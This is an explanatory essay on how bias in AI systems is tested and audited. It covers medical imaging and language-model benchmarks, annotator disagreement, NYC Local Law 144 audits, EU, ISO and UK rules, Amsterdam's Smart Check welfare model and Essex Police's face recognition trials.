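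Other research has settled part of the dispute. In *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in image-based models for disease detection* (2021), the same London team also found different error rates by race and sex. Correcting the test sets for differences in population and disease prevalence removed some but not all of the disparity. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* reports that gaps persist in a newer type of model that learns from both images and text. For example, underdiagnosis rates for women over 80 and women aged 18 to 40 differed by about 20 percentage points. Groups with more underdiagnosis tended to have less overdiagnosis, the pattern a single threshold would produce.

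Other researchers have found these gaps too, and both the test population and the threshold probably contribute to them. It is still unclear how much wrong labels contribute. To find out, researchers would need more accurate labels for a sample of patients from each group, for instance from CT scans or from several radiologists who reread the images without knowing the original label.

### Do tests of social bias predict what a language model does?

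Many tests of stereotyping in language models use pairs of sentences that are supposed to differ only in the group they mention. The tester checks which sentence the model assigns a higher probability. A model counts as unbiased if it assigns the stereotypical sentence the higher probability in half of the pairs.

*Stereotyping Norwegian Salmon* (Blodgett, Lopez and colleagues, 2021) examined four widely used benchmarks made of contrasting sentences. The benchmarks' makers often hadn't said clearly what they meant by a stereotype. Some sentences didn't express a harmful stereotype, and some pairs differed in more than the group mentioned. In an invented example, "The old man lost his keys" is paired with "The young woman lost her keys". Both age and gender change, so a preference for either sentence is hard to interpret.

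Flawed pairs can make a biased model look less biased. Suppose a model prefers the stereotype in 70% of the sound pairs, but half of all the pairs are so badly written that its choice is effectively random. Its overall score is 0.5 × 70% + 0.5 × 50% = 60%, which is half as far from the neutral score of 50% as its score on the sound pairs.

Newer tests have tried to fix some of these problems. Shiotani, Kaneko and Okazaki (2026), in *A Japanese Benchmark for Evaluating Social Bias in Reasoning*, keep the advice the same in each answer and vary only the reason for it. In one case, the user can't reach something on top of a cupboard, and the advice is to ask Lucas, a Dutch man standing nearby. The biased reason is that Lucas is Dutch and therefore tall, and the neutral one is that he is closest. A model therefore can't choose an answer just because its advice is more useful.

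The results were not very reliable for older models. Each of the 27 cases came in eight versions, which varied the instructions and the order of the answers. GPT-4o picked the neutral reason 81.9% of the time, but it changed its answer at least once in 22 of the 27 cases. GPT-5.2 and Claude 4 Sonnet did so in only two. The comparison is somewhat unfair to GPT-4o, because Shiotani and colleagues had selected cases in which it gave the biased answer.

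Saving computing power can change a bias score too. *Stress-Testing Efficient Responsible-AI Evaluation* (El Kady, Narayanan and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on BBQ, a benchmark that checks whether models answer questions with stereotypes when the text doesn't contain the answer. Processing more questions at once made little difference. Storing the models' numbers with only four bits of precision made two of the models less accurate and more biased on the text version of BBQ. The third, Gemma, became 7 points less accurate, but its bias score improved from 2.84 to 2.24 (lower is better), so the compressed model would look better to anyone who checked only the bias score.

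A reliable score can still fail to predict behaviour. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) gave models questionnaires on sexism, racism and morality that psychologists designed for people. The scores didn't match how the models behaved in realistic tasks, and sometimes the relationship was negative. One likely reason is that a statement such as "Women are too easily offended" triggers a model's safety training, while a request for a reference letter does not. A model could therefore reject every sexist statement in a questionnaire and still write weaker letters for women.

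Questions written for people may not measure the same trait in models. *Position* (2025), which argues against testing AI with human tests, gives the example of a personality question about being inventive. Open-mindedness explained about 36% of the variation in people's answers, but about 6% in language models' answers. This failure of measurement invariance makes a model's "personality score" close to meaningless.

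A developer who wants to know whether a model writes worse letters for women should test that directly, by requesting letters for identical careers under women's and men's names and comparing them. This takes more work than a questionnaire and covers only one task, but it depends on far fewer assumptions. Many benchmark developers don't check such assumptions. In the review of 445 benchmarks that Branford and Kraft cite, just under half came with no argument or evidence that they measured what they were supposed to.

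### When groups of annotators disagree

Comparing letters still requires someone to decide which letter is weaker. Many tests of harmful content also rely on human judgment. Several annotators label each text, and the benchmark treats the majority's answer as the ground truth. This works well if annotators disagree only because of occasional slips, but badly if groups of people consistently see the text differently.

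Suppose 20% of group A and 90% of group B find a certain kind of joke offensive, and 80% of the annotators come from A. A randomly chosen annotator then has a 0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × 90 = 34% chance of calling the joke offensive. With five annotators per joke, the majority will label about 22% of these jokes offensive. A filter that lets them all through will score 78% accuracy on the benchmark, even though 90% of B would object.

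More annotators from the same pool make this worse. With 25 per joke, the majority will label only about 5% of the jokes offensive, and the filter's accuracy will rise to 95%. The extra votes remove random variation, but they also remove nearly all of group B's influence on the labels. Hiring equal numbers from A and B would raise an annotator's chance of saying "offensive" to 55%, so the majority would usually side with B. The ground truth therefore depends on whom the benchmark's makers hired, and the makers of most popular language model benchmarks publish little about that.

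Annotators sometimes disagree because they hold different opinions, and sometimes because one of them misread the text, got tired or clicked the wrong button. *Are We Learning Yet?*, by Liao, Taori and colleagues, separates such errors from consistent disagreement, which it treats as a question of whether a benchmark's results apply to the wider task. Developers can tell the two apart by asking the same people again, since they will usually correct a slip but repeat an opinion. Developers can also check whether the answers differ by group. Shiotani and colleagues kept seven of their 27 cases even though only three of six human judges had picked the reason that the benchmark treats as neutral. With so few judges, we can't tell whether the other three were careless or had a different idea of bias.

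If the disagreement is real, a developer can keep every annotator's answer and report the system's accuracy against each group's majority. In the example, the filter that allows every joke would be right 100% of the time by A's standard and 0% by B's. The developer then has to choose which standard to use based on the filter's purpose. B's judgment should get more weight in a filter meant to protect members of B from abuse than in a general spam filter. This doesn't apply to diagnosing pneumonia from an X-ray, because the patient either has it or doesn't, so if two groups of doctors disagree, at least one group is wrong.

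## Do required audits catch these problems?

Researchers who test a system for bias can choose the groups and the metric that suit the system. A law that requires audits has to specify these choices or leave them to someone else. New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, specifies most of them. It bars employers from using an automated tool in hiring or promotion unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year and the employer has published a summary of the results.

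### How the impact ratio works

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) enforces the law, and DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) defines the calculation. For a tool that selects candidates, the auditor computes

impact ratio = (selection rate of a group) / (selection rate of the most selected group).

In the rule's worked example, a tool selects 52% of White applicants and 44% of Black applicants, so the impact ratio for Black applicants is 0.84. The auditor calculates impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two, using the same categories US employers use to report their workforce to the federal government.

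US regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule. Local Law 144 sets no pass mark, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool. (Federal law would also stop the employer from fixing the ratio with a separate cut-off for each race.)

The impact ratio is easy to calculate because it requires no ground truth, but for the same reason it does not measure accuracy. A tool that picked applicants by lottery would score close to 1. So would a tool that was accurate for men and no better than a lottery for women, as long as it selected the same share of each.

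### Equal at the median, unequal at the cut-off

Many hiring tools produce a score and leave the cut-off to the employer. For these tools, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the median of all applicants. In effect, the auditor assumes that every employer selects the top half of applicants.

Suppose scores in groups A and B both follow bell curves with an average of 100, but the standard deviation is 15 in A and 12 in B.

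| Cut-off | Share of A above it | Share of B above it | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85 | 84.1% | 89.4% | 0.94 |
| 100 (the median) | 50.0% | 50.0% | 1.00 |
| 110 | 25.2% | 20.2% | 0.80 |
| 125 | 4.8% | 1.9% | 0.39 |

The published audit would show perfect equality. An employer with hundreds of applicants for one job might well set the cut-off at 125, and would then select members of A at more than twice the rate of members of B.

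Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023), in *Local Law 144*, looked for this problem in data on 77,460 candidates from a recruitment company. The company had trained ten models to score candidates from 0 to 100 and used a cut-off of 50. Checking each model by gender and by ethnicity gave 20 comparisons. In three of them, a group's ratio was below 0.8 at the company's cut-off but not at the median. The difference was trivial in one of the three (0.80 at the median and 0.79 at the cut-off). In another, people of two or more ethnicities had a ratio of 0.88 at the median and 0.78 at the cut-off. In a fourth comparison, the ratio for Asian candidates was below 0.8 at the median but not at the cut-off.

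These differences are modest, partly because a cut-off of 50 was not very far from the median. Filippi and colleagues propose averaging the ratio over all possible cut-offs, but also say that auditors should use the real cut-off when they know it. Using the real cut-off seems better, because the average includes many cut-offs that no employer would use.

### Small groups, missing people and invented applicants

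An auditor may omit the impact ratio for a group that makes up less than 2% of the data, but the summary must still include the group's size, its selection rate and a justification for the exclusion. In DCWP's main example, the only ratio below 0.8 is 0.79, for Native American women. They are 17 of 2,571 applicants, so the auditor could omit this ratio, even though it is the only one that might concern a reader.

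There is a case for leniency with such small numbers. The tool selected seven of the 17 women, and selecting one more would have raised the ratio to 0.90. But a percentage of applicants is a poor way to define a small group. Among 100,000 applicants, a group of 1,900 would fall below the limit even though the standard error of its selection rate would be only about one percentage point. In DCWP's other example, with 168 applicants, the auditor has to calculate ratios for groups of four people.

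Many applicants don't state their race or sex, and the audits leave them out of their calculations. For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected every audit they could find up to early November 2024. Of the 116 audits, 83% were missing race or sex data for some applicants. Suppose the most selected group has a selection rate of 50%, and the tool selected 45 of the 100 known applicants in another group. The audit would report an impact ratio of 0.90 for the second group. But if 50 more applicants gave no details and all belonged to that group, its selection rate could be anywhere from 45/150 to 95/150, and its impact ratio from 0.60 to 1.27, depending on how many of them the tool selected.

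Using bounds of this kind, Gerchick and colleagues found that 70% of the published ratios could actually be below 0.8. They acknowledge that this is an extreme case, because the missing applicants won't all belong to one group. If the missing applicants have the same mix of groups as everyone else, the figure falls to 28%.

The law also allows test data in place of real applicants when an employer has too few for a "statistically significant" audit, a phrase the rule doesn't define. About 16% of the audit reports used such data. Some auditors generated applicants' scores with a random number function, so their audits couldn't show whether the tool was biased. In another case, the test data gave every group the same selection rate.

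Three quarters of the reports used data from real applicants, but auditors may pool data from several employers. Readers often couldn't tell how much of the data came from the company whose website they were on. A pooled audit can look fine even when one employer uses a cut-off that excludes a group.

### Who complies with Local Law 144?

*Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) cites a count of only nineteen published audits in the law's first six months. By late 2024, Gerchick and colleagues had found audits for about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies, although over 98% of these companies used applicant tracking software, according to an industry report. The researchers found a follow-up for only 13 of the 25 audit reports from 2023.

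Missing audits don't prove that employers broke the law. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule other conclusions. An employer that says it weighs the score equally with a CV is exempt, and nobody outside the company can easily check the claim.

Of the published audits, 53% had at least one impact ratio below 0.8. A full audit reports more than 20 ratios, many for small groups, and some will be low by chance, so the 53% figure doesn't show that half the tools discriminate. When two groups of 50 applicants have the same true selection rate of 50%, the ratio falls below 0.8 about a quarter of the time. The audits don't separate chance results from real disparities, and the law doesn't require anyone to investigate a low ratio.

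In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published a review that judged DCWP's enforcement between July 2023 and June 2025 "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the department had found one case of non-compliance among 32 companies, while the Comptroller's staff found 17 potential cases. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the department has promised to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations. Their firm, DCI Consulting, conducts the required audits and would gain from stricter enforcement.

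Better enforcement would produce more audits, but they would miss the same problems. Some people at the firms that sell these audits agree, including Filippi and colleagues at Holistic AI, one of the most common auditors. *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (Galdon Clavell and González Sendino, 2025) draws on work at the audit firm Eticas to describe problems with the law's data rules, groups and metrics.

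### The EU, ISO and UK requirements

The EU AI Act leaves more of the choices to developers. Its high-risk category includes tools for hiring, credit scoring and welfare decisions, as well as many biometric systems. Test data for these systems must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. It must also suit the people and setting the system is intended for. Developers must test against metrics and thresholds they defined beforehand. They must also state the system's accuracy in the instructions for use, with separate figures for specific groups where appropriate.

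This wording addresses the people the system is used on, whom Local Law 144's pooled data often don't represent. But the Act doesn't specify a metric or a maximum gap, and a representative test set can contain too few people from a small group to measure how the system performs for them. For most high-risk uses outside biometrics, developers also assess their own compliance without an outside auditor.

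The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. EU lawmakers have since agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and welfare, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products with their own safety laws, such as medical devices.

ISO/IEC 19795-10, an international standard from 2024, covers how to measure differences in a biometric system's performance between demographic groups. It includes formulas for the size of the differences and guidance on defining the groups. This should make results from different laboratories easier to compare, but whoever buys or regulates the system still has to decide how large a difference to accept.

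The UK government announced on 4 November 2026 that it would legislate on police use of biometrics. The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) promises rigorous, independent testing for bias by age, gender and race. A new watchdog could seek a court injunction against a force that breaks the rules, and a legal code of practice would set standards. The watchdog will also take over the functions of existing oversight bodies, according to the Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026).

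| | Groups | Metric | Threshold used in the test | Largest acceptable gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local Law 144 | City, from federal categories | City | Median for scored tools, employers' own decisions for others | None set |
| EU AI Act | Developer | Developer | Developer | None set |
| ISO/IEC 19795-10 | Tester | Tester, with the standard's formulas | Tester or client | Buyer or regulator |
| Planned UK law | Government (age, gender and race) | Not in the announcement | Not in the announcement | Not in the announcement |

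The gaps in the UK plan matter most, because a police force or vendor that chose its own metric and threshold could pass almost any test. From 2027, forces can adopt a new algorithm for searching police photos. The Home Office already describes the algorithm as "without bias", but its announcement gives no threshold or error rates.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam voluntarily went well beyond these requirements, so its experience is a good test of whether careful auditing works. Starting in 2019, the city developed Smart Check, a model to decide which welfare applications to investigate. Officials hoped to investigate fewer people and find more errors. Investigators can demand bank statements or visit an applicant's home, and more than half of investigations found nothing wrong, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

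The city trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. It chose a type of model whose workings people can inspect, and used 15 characteristics, such as assets and earlier benefits, but not gender, nationality or age. Its data protection officer, a city privacy commission and the consultancy Deloitte all approved. Feedback from the Participation Council, a 15-member body that included welfare recipients, led the city to drop age and several other variables, but in March 2022 the council still called for an end to the experiment. It argued that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, so screening everyone with an algorithm was disproportionate. That objection would apply even to a perfectly fair model, so testing for bias could not resolve it.

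Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* analyses results the city calculated for the journalists. The original model treated Dutch and non-Dutch applicants as follows.

| | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of the whole group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
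| Wrongly flagged, out of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

By the last measure, the model was biased against Dutch applicants. The city chose the measure in the second row because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. That measure is also practical, because investigators can calculate it without checking anybody the model didn't flag. But judging by the figures, 47% of the Dutch and 60% of the non-Dutch applicants in the data deserved investigation. Even if the second row were equal for both groups, a non-Dutch applicant with nothing to investigate would be about 30% more likely to be flagged than a Dutch applicant in the same position.

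The city then ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The city had also checked its caseworkers, which few organisations do, and found that they instead wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often.

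To correct the model, the data scientists reweighted its training data. Among applications that deserved investigation, they gave less weight to people with a non-Western nationality and more to people with a Western one. Among the rest, they did the reverse. This weakened the statistical link between non-Western applicants' characteristics and the label "investigate". On past data, the model then wrongly flagged almost the same share of each group.

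The original model already wrongly flagged full-time parents more often than other people, and the correction widened that gap. The city had not tested for differences by parenthood. The gap in the last row of the table also grew. Unequal base rates generally prevent equality on all the measures at once, but a more accurate model can narrow several gaps together, so Lighthouse Reports goes too far in calling such trade-offs mathematically guaranteed.

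### What the tests on past applications missed

By 2023 Smart Check had passed the city's own audit. Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*, the model's public entry, reports that Smart Check treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics and assessed applications better than staff did. The city then used it on nearly 1,600 live applications.

The bias returned in the opposite direction. Women were 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants were more likely than non-Dutch ones. The model also increased the number of investigations and was hardly better than caseworkers at finding applications that needed investigating.

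Lighthouse Reports blames the extra investigations on a threshold that was too low. A higher threshold could have reduced the number of flags. More than half of the training cases deserved investigation, while caseworkers normally flagged about 7% of people. If a model flags 60% of the cases that deserve investigation and 20% of the others, 25% of its flags are wrong in a test set where half of the cases deserve investigation. The same model, with the same error rates, is wrong in 82% of its flags when only 7% of cases deserve investigation.

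Nobody has established why the bias changed direction. The applicants may have changed since 2022, or the reweighting may have overcorrected. The city admitted that the labels were open to interpretation, so the investigators in the pilot may have judged cases differently from their predecessors. Chance could also have contributed. If the pilot covered 800 men and 800 women and wrongly flagged 15% of the men, a rate 22% higher for women would be 18.3%. With no true difference, a gap at least that large would arise about 8% of the time.

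The project team wanted another 12 months to improve the model, but Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot in November 2023. The city estimates that it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 on Deloitte. Stopping was reasonable, since the model was biased and offered no gain in accuracy. But the city went back to using caseworkers, who were also biased against women and Dutch nationals according to its own analysis. It has repeatedly postponed a promised report on human bias.

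An auditor who checked only the reweighted model's results on past applications would have approved it. The live pilot caught the problem because investigators looked into the flagged cases and the city compared the results by group again. Local Law 144 comes closer to the pilot's checks than a single test before launch does, because it requires a new audit every year, usually with data from real use. But the audit does not measure whether the tool's decisions were right.

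### The Essex Police pause

Essex Police began using live face recognition in August 2024, with software from the company Corsight. Cameras scan passers-by and compare their faces with a watchlist of wanted or missing people. The force commissioned tests from the University of Cambridge and the National Physical Laboratory, but the Cambridge research only began in January 2025, according to Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause*. The campaign group Big Brother Watch (2026) says the cameras had scanned 2.5 million people before the force paused their use.

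In the Cambridge study, 188 actors walked past police vans during real deployments in Chelmsford. Wilding and Booth report in *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias* that the system correctly identified about half of those on the watchlist. It identified men more often than women, and Black participants significantly more often than others. A White person on the watchlist was therefore more likely to be missed than a Black person.

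False matches were rare, but four of the six people misidentified were Black, compared with a quarter of the sample. The researchers thought this was unlikely to be due to chance alone. If each false match had a one in four chance of involving a Black participant, four or more of the six would be Black about 4% of the time. If one fewer had been Black, the equivalent figure would be 17%, so the finding depends on a single person.

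Essex Police paused deployments when it received the Cambridge report. NPL's results arrived three months later. Biometric Update's *Essex police resume Corsight AI LFR with 57 arrests no false matches* gives NPL's identification rate as 89%, far above the Cambridge figure. NPL used the same recorded footage as in its earlier tests for other forces, while the Cambridge actors walked past cameras on an ordinary deployment, so the Cambridge figure is probably the better guide to how the system performs in Chelmsford.

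NPL also found that the software identified Black men most often and White men least often, but the difference was not statistically significant. Science & Technology in Policing's *Fairness and Accuracy of Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition Algorithm* reports no significant differences at thresholds of 55 and 63, but does not report the same for 50, the third threshold NPL considered. The lack of significance is only weakly reassuring, because the Cambridge study had found a significant difference in the same direction.

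Essex Police's *Live Facial Recognition* (2026) explains why the force resumed deployments at a threshold of 55. The police's chief scientific adviser recommended against a threshold below 50 without exceptional need, because of false alarms, and against one above 55, because the system would miss more offenders. The force consulted a data ethics committee and says it relied on both studies. It also reviewed its earlier deployments and found no sign of a disparity after an alert, intervention or arrest.

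That review can't settle the question the Cambridge study raised. A wanted person whom the cameras miss produces no alert, so police have no record of the miss. The force also doesn't routinely record the demographics of its watchlists, so it can't compare them with the demographics of the people it finds. The same limits apply to the first 22 deployments after the pause, which produced 173 alerts and 57 arrests from 353,000 attempted matches.

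Corsight says it has changed the software to reduce the disparity and is working on further changes, so the two studies may not describe the version in use. ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026), the regulator's post that revealed the pause, calls for all forces to test routinely for bias. To detect missed matches, the tests have to include people the tester already knows are present. After each major update, Essex Police could use the Cambridge researchers' method of putting volunteers on a watchlist and sending them past the cameras.
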